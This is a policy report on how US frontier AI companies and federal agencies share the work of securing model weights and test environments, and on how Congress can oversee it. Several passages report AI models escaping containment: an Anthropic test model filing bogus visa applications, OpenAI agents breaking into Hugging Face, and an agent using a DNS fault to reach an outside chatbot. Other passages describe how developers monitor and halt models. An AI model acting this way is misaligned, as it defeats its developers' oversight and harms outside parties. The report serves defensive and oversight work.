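# How US companies and government coordinate on secure AI development, and what congressional oversight can do to encourage it

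## Secure AI development and the bodies responsible for it

Secure AI development means protecting AI models, and the secrets, data and computers that go into them, from theft, tampering and escape while a company builds, tests and runs the models. Escape here means that a model under test reaches systems its developer did not give it access to. In the United States, this work falls first to the frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Several federal agencies advise these companies, test their models or investigate when something goes wrong. Most of this cooperation is voluntary.

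### What needs protecting

A model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, get more attention than any other asset. Training a frontier model takes a vast amount of computing, but anyone with access to the finished weights can copy them by file transfer. Whoever holds the copy can run the model, retrain it or remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Weights are also hard to secure because the servers that answer customers need them in memory all day. CSET, a research center on security and technology at Georgetown University, warned in 2025 that, for this reason, even developing the option to secure some weights against state attackers could take years.

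Training methods are the know-how behind the weights: which data to mix, which settings keep a long training run stable, and which shortcuts reduce the computing needed. A rival who learns them can build a comparable model on its own chips. A method may fit on one page or in one engineer's memory, so limits on large file transfers do little to prevent leaks. Training data need protection from tampering as well as theft, since an attacker who slips chosen examples into the data (data poisoning) can plant faults in the finished model. Test environments, the closed-off computers where developers try out unreleased models, have to block attackers and also keep the model from getting out. The technical limits that confine the model are known as containment. Credentials, meaning passwords, digital keys and access tokens, and the permissions a company grants its staff give access to all of these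 assets, so an attacker with the right engineer's login may not need any sophisticated technique.

Secure AI development is distinct from model safety, which concerns how a model behaves, such as whether it deceives users or helps one of them make a weapon. It is also distinct from customers' secure use of AI, such as how much access a bank gives a purchased AI agent (a model that takes actions with software on its own).

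A single incident can involve model behavior, secure development and secure use. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, report that a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not hack anything, since the form was open to everyone. Filing a bogus application is a fault in the model's behavior. Containment also failed, because a model under test could reach a live government website and submit forms there, and that is a matter of secure development. A customer who gives the same model a web browser has a problem of secure use, because they must decide which forms it may submit without a person's approval.

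### The threats

Foreign intelligence services want weights and methods for their countries' programs, and they have the money and patience to recruit staff as well as break into networks. Criminals look for things to sell or hold for ransom. Insiders already have access. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's AI trade secrets to benefit China. Models can also leave their test environments, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

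Specialists have tended to put the threat from states first. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) draws on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts, who identified and ranked the work the field most needs. They ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets first for importance, and the study of "AI self-attacks", in which a system attacks the computers that host it, fifth for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's twelve authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing and audits to AI developers. That is a reason to discount the high rankings of testing and auditing, but not much of a reason to doubt the top ranking of deterrence, which Irregular does not sell.

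### The federal bodies

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards and guidance but cannot force companies to follow them. According to NIST (2026), its AI security work includes a general risk management framework, secure software practices for developers of generative models, a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, and "control overlays", which are sets of security controls adapted to AI systems. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also gave NIST the job of working with industry to bring AI into the standards for responding to security incidents (Raunak and Cihon, 2026, *AI Incident Management*).

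The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of NIST, is the developers' main point of contact in the federal government. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also evaluates foreign models, looks for backdoors in them, and helps industry write voluntary standards.

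The center has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and NIST (2025) confirmed that it would remain part of the agency. Its current name, CAISSI, followed President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026), and was in use in the press by 12 October. The order told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). Official documents written since the order therefore use "SI" for what earlier ones call "AI".

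CAISSI is tiny for a body with so many duties. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in.

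Who directs the center's work is also uncertain. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to co-manage the center. Two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried in November. They said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence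 and perhaps more money.

ABC News also reports that the center has stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. The first claim seems too sweeping, because it fits the center's safety evaluations of particular models better than its guidance. NIST lists new guidance from the center on preparing for incidents during training and evaluation. The title uses "Super Intelligence", so the guidance came after the September order. A draft on another subject is open for public comment until 22 February 2027.

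The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's classified networks. In 2023 it set up an AI Security Center to help companies defend AI systems against foreign attackers, and the center has since issued public guidance with partner agencies. Executive Order 14409 also gave the NSA the role of judging which new models exceed a classified threshold of cyber capability.

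The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps owners of critical infrastructure defend theirs. It can issue binding security directives to federal agencies but not to AI companies. It works with industry through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, announced in 2021, which has run practice exercises for AI incidents. CSET proposed using the collaborative to pass more threat intelligence to frontier developers.

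The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates computer intrusions, theft of trade secrets and foreign spying inside the United States. Much of its work begins after a crime, though its agents also warn companies that they have become targets.

The Energy Department's national laboratories have classified knowledge of weapons, which CAISI's unclassified tests do not draw on. Under a 2024 agreement between the Commerce and Energy departments, the laboratories and CAISI have worked on tests that use classified data to judge chemical and biological risks. CSET noted that the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration has examined Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks. These tests measure what a model can do, which indicates how much harm a thief could cause with its weights, but they do not measure how well the owner guards the model.

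The Office of Science and Technology Policy, one of two White House bodies that steer policy, advises the president and coordinates research policy across the agencies. It has no authority over companies, and its influence in this field comes largely from Kratsios and his reported role in running CAISSI.

The other is the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, which Trump announced on 4 October 2026 to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. Its other members include Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff. As DiMolfetta pointed out in *US spy chief tapped as White House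 AI czar* (2026), the appointment gives an intelligence chief a leading part in domestic technology and economic policy.

### The missing federal requirement

No federal law in force sets general security requirements for frontier developers, though other laws address parts of the problem. Criminal statutes punish people who hack into a company or steal its trade secrets. Defense contractors must protect the sensitive government information they hold. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that deceives its customers about security. But none of these sets a minimum standard for guarding model weights or containing a model during testing. California comes somewhat closer. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish and follow their own plans for securing unreleased weights.

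The federal gap is partly deliberate. When Trump and six companies signed the September accord, a set of voluntary commitments, Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

Ten days later, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and other incidents, the leaders of the SI Force declared that companies must report such incidents at once and repair the damage, and that this was "not optional". Curi and colleagues observe that the statement left penalties and enforcement unclear. It also cited no statute, referring instead to a memorandum of understanding with the companies, apparently the September accord, and breaking a voluntary accord is not in itself illegal. The president created the SI Force, and Congress has given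 it no power to fine or inspect anyone. Its demand may still influence companies that want government contracts and goodwill.

### The committees of Congress

Congress could pass a binding requirement, and it can also examine how the agencies manage without one. No single committee oversees secure AI development. Each chamber's rules divide the work by agency and by field of law, roughly as follows.

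| Body or matter | House committees | Senate committees |
|---|---|---|
| NIST, CAISSI, Office of Science and Technology Policy | Science, Space, and Technology | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| Business conduct of AI companies, Federal Trade Commission | Energy and Commerce | Commerce, Science, and Transportation |
| CISA | Homeland Security | Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs |
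| NSA | Intelligence; Armed Services | Intelligence; Armed Services |
| FBI, trade secret and hacking law | Judiciary; Intelligence for counterintelligence | Judiciary; Intelligence for counterintelligence |
| Energy Department laboratories | Science, Space, and Technology; Armed Services for nuclear weapons work | Energy and Natural Resources; Armed Services for nuclear weapons work |
| Export controls on AI technology | Foreign Affairs | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs |

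Some committees have authority that spans these jurisdictions. The appropriations committees decide how much CAISI can spend. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate's homeland security committee can investigate almost any federal program. The House also has a select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which has taken an interest in the theft of American technology. The House must renew that committee in each new Congress, and the next one convenes in January 2027.

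The recent shift toward the White House makes the division harder to work with. As long as CAISSI's staff answer to the Commerce Department, the science and commerce committees know whom to call. Presidents of both parties have often refused to let White House advisers testify, so officials who move there may be harder to question. No single committee is the natural overseer of the SI Force. Clayton answers to the intelligence committees, Ferguson to the commerce committees, Michael to the armed services committees, and Kupor to the committees that oversee the civil service.

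## What the recommended security practices are

There is no federal rulebook, so developers work from expert reports, government guidance, their own published promises and, in California, a statute. People in the field often call all of these "standards", but the consequences for a company that ignores one can range from nothing to a lawsuit, depending on which it is.

### Best practices, standards, frameworks and laws

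A best practice is a security measure that experts recommend but that is not legally binding by itself, such as keeping few copies of a model's weights. An outsider would struggle to tell whether a company had followed that advice, because it sets no limit on the number of copies. A standard turns such advice into a written specification that an assessor can check, covering how many copies may exist, which machines may hold them, and who must approve a new one. Standards are also voluntary until a law or contract adopts them.

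A company's own framework states what it will do as its models become more capable. Many frameworks include conditions for halting development, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the independent evaluator METR. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development, not only before release, once a model reaches the capability level the company calls Critical. An internal advisory group recommends the safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. OpenAI therefore writes and interprets its own rules, and can change them. A company cannot rewrite a legal requirement in this way, and a regulator or court can enforce it.

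OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a voluntary commitment, but EU law requires frontier developers to adopt a similar policy, according to Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit California and EU rules (OpenAI, 2026). It kept the Preparedness Framework for its wider approach, including internal practices that go beyond the law.

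### A cap on outgoing data, from advice to law

A cap on how much data can leave the network that holds the weights is a good example to follow through these categories because its arithmetic is simple. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights, and the developer stores each one in two bytes. The weights then take up 2,000 gigabytes. A thief could copy them in about 27 minutes over a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. If at most 10 gigabytes can leave the network each day, copying them takes 200 days. That gives the security team time to notice the leak, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

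The thief can shorten the wait by rounding each parameter to half a byte, a common way to make models cheaper to run. This somewhat lowers the model's quality but shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes, which takes 50 days to copy. If the developer runs the model at ten sites, each with its own daily allowance of 10 gigabytes, a thief who has broken into all ten can copy the smaller file in five days. The cap doesn't prevent someone from stealing a disk that holds the model, or from using distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the original's answers.

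A busy public service could not operate under a cap of 10 gigabytes a day. Models read and write text in word fragments called tokens, at roughly four bytes each, so the cap would allow about 2.5 billion tokens a day, and the leading services produce far more. The cap suits the networks where a company stores weights and trains models. Servers that answer customers need other protection, such as an interface that lets text out but gives nobody a way to read the weights.

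In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the nonprofit research organization RAND recommended physical limits on bandwidth as one of several measures that developers should start on early because they take years. A newer security standard has since turned this best practice into a rule that an assessor could check, which requires large transfers to travel on physical media. Its drafters are unsure that the rule is workable. In *Open questions*, they warn that it would severely restrict or rule out training one model across distant sites if nobody can secure fast network connections.

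Anthropic adopted the measure in May 2025, when it limited outgoing bandwidth as part of a stricter tier of its own safety policy. California's law holds the largest developers to their published security plans. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to TensorFeed's *OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework compliance era*. The law does not mention a cap on outgoing data, but a developer that includes one in its published framework and then ignores it can face a penalty. Developers can reduce this risk by describing their controls vaguely, and the law lets them withhold details that would help an attacker.

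### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 study also introduced the scale that most of the field now uses. The researchers interviewed 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier companies and six national security officials. They listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting out-of-date software to bribery and armed break-in, and asked the experts to rate from 1 to 5 how feasible each was for five classes of attacker.

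The scores determined the security level of most controls. A control that blocks an attack belongs to the lowest level whose attacker scored above 1 for that attack. Almost anyone can exploit outdated software, so updating software promptly belongs in the lowest level. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes of attacker and higher for state agencies, so defenses against those attacks appear only in the top two levels.

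| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Updated software, multi-factor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for an easy target | One specialist, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Encrypted storage, access by job role, penetration tests |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten specialists, several months, up to $1 million | Few central copies, few people with access, copy-resistant interfaces, an insider threat program |
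| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Stronger isolation of weights, physical limits on outgoing data, closer checks on staff and suppliers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Completely isolated networks, purpose-built hardware, guarded facilities |

Each level includes the protections of the levels below it. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes prescriptive requirements, which specify measures, from outcome-based requirements, which specify results. The scale combines the two. The attacker column gives the outcome, and the controls are RAND's best guess at how to achieve it. A company that installed all the controls badly could still lose its weights to an amateur.

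The evidence for the lower levels is stronger than for the upper ones. RAND's experts largely agreed about what amateurs, criminals and insiders can do, but they disagreed much more about what states can do, especially about side-channel attacks (reading secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions) and how many undisclosed software flaws an intelligence service holds.

RAND also listed urgent measures, most of which it thought companies could carry out within about a year. Many are SL3 controls from the table. The others include a security plan focused on weight theft, overlapping layers of defense, and simulated attacks by outside testers. The hardest measure is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted or isolated while processing it, so that even the server's administrator cannot read the weights.

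Companies do not publish their security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on parts of SL4. This is one specialist's impression, but if it is right, most companies' model weights are exposed to a determined foreign intelligence service.

### Why a company cannot reach SL5 alone

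In 2024 RAND judged it infeasible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable attackers, and thought the missing defenses might take five years to develop. Money alone would not have been enough, because some of the necessary products did not exist.

Chips and buildings are still weak points. *Security architecture*, part of the newer standard, notes that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to isolate their memory and verify code, and that the makers of commercial AI chips don't design them to resist physical attacks. An attacker might also smuggle data out by combining operations that are each permitted. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, no existing facility can make full use of a frontier model and also defend it against a top-priority state operation. IFP estimated that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost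 tens of billions of dollars.

Companies cannot buy some of the other things SL5 requires. Commercial testers cannot reproduce the most advanced techniques of state hackers, and companies cannot grant their own staff the security clearances needed to read classified warnings. A company that spent heavily on SL5 would also bear the whole cost while competitors spent their money on better models, and much of the harm from a theft would fall on other people. Some of the people behind IFP's proposal helped create the RAND scale, so the proposal is weak independent evidence that SL5 is the right goal. But IFP's recommendation is fairly modest, since it would have the government develop the tools so that SL5 is available if a model ever needs it, without requiring every developer to adopt it now. RAND likewise took no position on which models should have which level of security.

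### What has changed since 2024

The biggest revision concerns the top level, Security Level 5 (SL5). A task force run by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, has produced a draft technical standard as its main product, according to IST's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) was published in March and updated in June. It contains 43 controls and aims for security that can withstand attacks by states by 2028 or 2029, close to what RAND's five-year estimate implied. This first version concentrates on facilities, hardware and staff because companies have to plan those years ahead. The team is now building mock SL5 data centers in coordination with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training program.

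The SL5 standard also covers more than RAND's 2024 study, which dealt only with the theft of weights. It adds protection for research secrets, the data that go into a model and the model's outputs, and it addresses tampering and sabotage as well as theft. The SL5 *Threat model* treats a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, as a kind of insider that may sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. The events of summer 2026 suggest that this addition was sensible.

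The July 2026 field-wide agenda by Gekker and colleagues suggests that progress on hardware has been slow. The experts they consulted ranked confidential computing fourth for importance and a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth. RAND had recommended both two years earlier. The two documents share some authors, which explains part of the resemblance, but the ranking came from a wider group of experts. The agenda's attention to AI agents is new, and the experts ranked detailed, auditable permissions for agents third, above both hardware measures.

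The feasibility scores in RAND's scale may be becoming outdated. They described attackers in 2024, and RAND warned that some scores could change substantially. AI models that find software flaws on their own may let ten criminals do what once took a hundred state employees. If so, defenses built to the 2024 SL3 list might no longer stop SL3 attackers.

### What NIST, the NSA and CISA recommend

NIST's main document for model developers, Special Publication 800-218A (July 2024), adds AI-specific tasks to the agency's general framework for secure software development. It recommends that developers protect model weights and training data from unauthorized access and changes, check the data's integrity before training, and monitor the development environment for suspicious activity. Ordinary software security practices, such as tracking where components come from and fixing reported flaws, also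 apply to models.

The NIST profile lists tasks but doesn't say how strong the protection must be. A developer could follow the recommendation on weights with a control that stops only an amateur or with one that stops an intelligence service, and NIST leaves the choice to the developer's own risk assessment. RAND's levels do specify the strength of protection, so the two documents are more useful together.

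The NSA and CISA have issued several pieces of joint guidance with the FBI and allied governments. Guidelines from November 2023, led by CISA and its British counterpart, cover secure design, development, deployment and operation for AI providers. *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, from April 2024, is more specific about model weights. It recommends storing them in a protected vault or a separate enclave, hardening every interface that reaches them, and disabling hardware communication features that the machine does not need. However, the agencies wrote it for organizations that run AI systems others built, so a frontier developer has to adapt it. Guidance on data security from May 2025 recommends digital signatures to detect changes to a dataset, records of where the data came from, and checks for poisoned examples.

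None of these documents explains how a frontier AI developer could withstand an operation that a foreign state has made a top priority. Members of Congress have proposed that the NSA write guidance that comes closer.

NIST has been releasing its newer work as drafts. Its Cyber AI Profile applies its widely used Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, defending networks with AI, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST held a workshop on the preliminary draft and took comments in January 2026, according to Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*. Many companies already organize their security around the framework, which should make the profile easy to adopt. But the profile addresses organizations of every kind, including ones as different as a bank that uses a chatbot and a company that trains one.

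The control overlays that NIST proposed in August 2025 may matter more for frontier developers. They include one for AI developers, and all are based on Special Publication 800-53, the federal catalog of security controls, which the SL5 standard also builds on. Federal agencies must already apply this catalog to their own systems, so the developer overlay could become a condition of government contracts with little rewriting.

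### Containment

Most of this guidance assumes a human attacker, but containment has to work against the model itself, which may be good at finding software flaws and can try thousands of approaches. The recommended approach is to run the model in an isolated environment, give it few credentials, monitor it with systems it can't reach, and have a way to stop it quickly. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026 after the July break-in at Hugging Face, is the most detailed recent example. It divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, with a safety review before each move to the next stage.

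During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not yet trust training to keep a model from doing harm. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), it trains frontier models without live internet access, inside three nested barriers. A sandbox restricts what the model's programs may do, a virtual machine separates them from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models look for ways through these barriers.

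Limiting the credentials a model can reach reduces the damage it can do if a barrier fails. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described cuts to standing privileges, meaning access that stays open whether or not a task needs it. The company also removed shared services that could give a model a path from one system to another, which is how the July escape began.

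OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which look for unauthorized access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. In August the company estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity being monitored. A developer in a close race therefore has a strong reason to monitor less, unless its competitors devote the same share of computing to monitoring.

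OpenAI built a central system that tracks all of its research jobs and can stop a model. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. The halt happens in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function into an experiment.

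OpenAI loosens the restrictions before releasing the model to the public. Once the model passes review for internal use, employees can run it with access to the internet and company systems, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). These systems include the company's internal chat and source code, 日本時事新聞 adds. OpenAI then relies more on behavioral tests and monitoring than on isolating the model. A rule that covered only test environments would therefore miss a stage in which a model can do serious damage inside the company that developed it. All these details come from OpenAI, whose description of its own controls is weaker evidence than an outsider's test of them would be.

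### When a company follows the guidelines and a model still escapes

A company could follow every published guideline and still have a model leave its test environment. Something fairly close to this happened at OpenAI on 20 September 2026. The company had spent the weeks after July strengthening isolation and monitoring, but an agent working on a search task found a fault in the configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors detected this within 15 minutes, a person began checking three minutes later, and staff stopped the job after about two and a half hours. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

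A company can comply with the guidelines and still have inadequate containment, so an escape like this does not prove that it was careless. An assessor who read OpenAI's plans would have found the network isolation that the guidelines call for, but only someone who tried to get out would have found the DNS route. Assessments of containment therefore need hostile testing as well as a review of documents.

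The response is easier to judge than the escape. OpenAI's August rules told staff to pause an activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes of a highest-priority alert. The September job ran far longer than that, so the alert had a lower priority, staff misjudged it, or they did not follow the rule. A 35-second halt would have helped little if most of the delay came before anyone gave the order. The November measures address that delay more directly, because the system now pauses the work automatically when monitors detect a model on the internet.

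American courts have long refused to treat common practice as a complete defense against negligence claims. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs lacked working radios, even though few tug owners supplied them at the time. A developer could likewise follow every published guideline and still lose if a court found that the guidelines omitted an obvious and affordable precaution. Following the guidelines would still help the developer's case, because they are evidence of what careful companies do.

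In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The goal is a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. A newly discovered escape route would immediately undermine that argument, and the developer would have to repair the argument before resuming training, whereas a checklist would stay the same until somebody updated it. OpenAI calls its guidelines best practices and full safety cases an aspiration, and acknowledges that aviation's rigor is hard to match because new abilities appear at each level of capability.

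## Why companies and government each hold part of the job

The government could leave secure AI development to the companies, as it leaves most corporate security, or take it over, as it did with nuclear weapons. The case for sharing the work has five premises:

1. A stolen or escaped model can harm people outside the company that built it.
2. A company that bears only part of the loss, and is racing rivals, spends too little on security.
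3. The strongest state attackers can overcome any defense a company builds alone.
4. The government has intelligence, personnel vetting and classified testing that companies lack.
5. Companies have the models and the engineering knowledge that the government lacks.

Harm to outsiders and underspending would justify some government action, but a fine or a binding rule might be enough. Cooperation is necessary only if each side has something the other needs and can't easily buy or build.

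### Harm to outsiders and the incentive to underspend

CSET warned that the Chinese Communist Party could rapidly adapt stolen American models to its own ends. A model that escapes can also do damage, even if no one steals it. In OpenAI's July 2026 test, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which had no part in the test.

The theft of a model endangers the public mainly when the model's abilities are dangerous and still rare. If another developer gives away a comparable model a few months later, the thief has gained only those months. That matters little to the public if the model writes better advertising copy, but a few months may be enough to break into a great many systems if the model finds software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. This is a reason to aim security policy at models with dangerous, rare abilities rather than at AI in general.

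Developers have an incentive to underspend on security because others bear part of the cost of a theft. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion and everyone else $8 billion, and that a $300 million security program would cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points. The program is worth $200 million to the developer and $1 billion to society as a whole. A developer that considers only its own finances will reject it. Competition strengthens that incentive, because a rival that skips the program can spend the $300 million on computing.

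Many people in the industry reject this picture. Arnold (2025) describes their view in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, though he disagrees with it. They think companies need no heavy regulation to make them careful, because companies already want to avoid both Chinese domination and disasters caused by their own models. The industry view is partly right. The developer in the example would pay for any equally effective program that cost less than $200 million. Gekker and colleagues estimate that companies could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with private money, so the shortfall should be worst at the top of the scale. But fear of Chinese domination closes less of the gap than it seems to, because one company's caution achieves little if a thief can steal a similar model from a careless rival.

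### What companies cannot do alone

Arnold cites an April 2025 report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, which described attacks that could paralyze a data center for less than $20,000. Plenty of criminals could afford that, and a company with billions in funding can presumably afford to block it, so the finding is better evidence that companies underspend on security than that states can defeat any private defense. Gladstone's warning about hardware is better evidence of the limits of private defense. The consultancy found that Chinese-made parts could give attackers a way in, and that developers often had no other supplier. One company cannot rebuild a supply chain or run counterintelligence against the foreign officers trying to recruit its staff.

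The government has also failed to protect its own secrets. In 2015, the Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers, widely believed to be working for China, had taken background-check records on about 21.5 million people. In 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools. These failures are good reasons not to treat government involvement as a guarantee of security, and to give agencies as few copies of company secrets as possible. But they aren't evidence that companies would be better protected without NSA warnings or FBI investigations.

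Personnel vetting is the clearest example of what companies cannot buy. Most technology companies check criminal records and past employment. A federal clearance investigation also looks at finances, foreign contacts, travel and drug use, and an applicant who lies may face legal consequences as well as losing the job. Gekker and colleagues point to North Korean operatives who used stolen identities and AI-generated pictures to get remote jobs at American companies. An ordinary background check may find nothing wrong with a stolen identity, because it belongs to a real person.

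Clearances are slow and intrusive, though, and many leading AI researchers are foreign citizens, who generally cannot hold one. Gekker and colleagues concede that overly strict vetting can slow research and drive away talent. They suggest that the government could instead check selected risks, such as ties to foreign intelligence, without issuing a formal clearance. That would cover more staff, but it would not let them read classified warnings. Congress would need to decide what happens to an employee who fails a secret check and wants to contest it.

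Sharing intelligence has a similar limit, because an agency that tells a company what it knows about an attacker may reveal how it found out. CSET acknowledges that some intelligence is too sensitive to share, but says agencies can still teach what they have learned from running secure facilities. They can also have their own hackers attack a company's defenses and report the weaknesses without explaining every technique. Either would help a developer more than a vague warning that a foreign state is interested in the company.

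### What the government cannot do alone

The government paid for and helped develop many earlier strategic technologies, so its officials knew how they worked. Private companies developed frontier AI, and CSET describes the work as relatively opaque to the government. Gekker and colleagues conclude from this history that public-private security partnerships may transfer badly to AI, because they have mostly worked where the government was the main developer and could build security into the design from the start.

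Engineering knowledge matters as much as access to the models. An official can propose a cap on data leaving a cluster, but the company's engineers know whether the cap would stall a training run, which shared services are easily overlooked, and which staff need access to the weights. A rule written without their input may be unworkable or easy to evade.

The government might try to build its own frontier models instead. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers a joint project in which the United States, its allies and companies would train frontier models at heavily secured sites. Belfield expected that scaling up training until 2030 would take hundreds of billions of dollars in investment, and that such institutions might take years or decades to build. The government might also try to compel companies under the Defense Production Act,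 a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defense. The government could perhaps obtain a copy of a model this way, but the copy would soon be out of date, and the government would still need willing engineers to make the next one.

### Who does what

CSET gives the government three tasks: sharing its security expertise and intelligence, making frontier development more transparent, and helping to develop best practices.

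CSET wants the NSA and CAISI to explore how to help companies reach the highest levels of security. It also wants DARPA and IARPA, the research agencies of the Pentagon and the intelligence community, to fund work on secure interfaces to models. Under its proposals, the Department of Homeland Security would prepare for emergencies that start with an AI system and spread across industries.

On transparency, companies would publish the documents that define how their models should behave, evidence about how they manage risk, and who has access to their most powerful capabilities. They would give more sensitive information to CAISSI or to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export control office. Employees would have a protected way to report that a company had broken its stated commitments. On best practices, CAISSI would convene experts to work out how companies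 should identify risks, set limits on them, test for them, reduce them and assign responsibility.

CSET says existing powers and budgets could cover many of these measures, which is plausible for sharing expertise and convening experts. Transparency is harder, because companies with something embarrassing to disclose have the most reason to refuse, and CSET accepts that Congress may have to require disclosure. CSET's plan also includes little about penalties, which are a weakness in the present division of labor too.

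| Task | Companies | Government | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect threats | Monitor their own networks, staff and models | NSA and FBI track foreign attackers; CISA issues warnings | Each side sees only part of an attack |
| Write practices | Write their own frameworks and help draft outside standards | NIST, CAISSI, NSA and CISA publish voluntary guidance | Little guidance on top-priority state attacks |
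| Pay | Fund their own security | Funds its own guidance, testing and some research | No company has a commercial reason to pay for SL5 |
| Test | Attack their own systems and hire outside testers | CAISSI and the Energy Department's laboratories test what models can do | Few government tests of a company's defenses |
| Check | Review their own compliance and sometimes hire auditors | No federal law requires security inspections of developers | A company can decline to be checked |
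| Punish | Dismiss or sue insiders | Prosecutes thieves and pursues deceptive claims; California can penalize large developers that break their published plans | No general federal penalty for weak security |

### Who should pay

In the invented example, the developer would contribute up to $200 million to the $300 million program. If the public paid slightly more than the missing $100 million, the developer would accept and outsiders would avoid an expected loss of $800 million, which is the economic case for cost sharing. Gekker and colleagues list several ways to share the cost, including direct funding for shared facilities, tax incentives, and government purchases reserved for companies that reach a verified security level. They also suggest imposing the same baseline on every developer, which costs the Treasury little and ensures that complying doesn't put any company at a disadvantage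 to its rivals.

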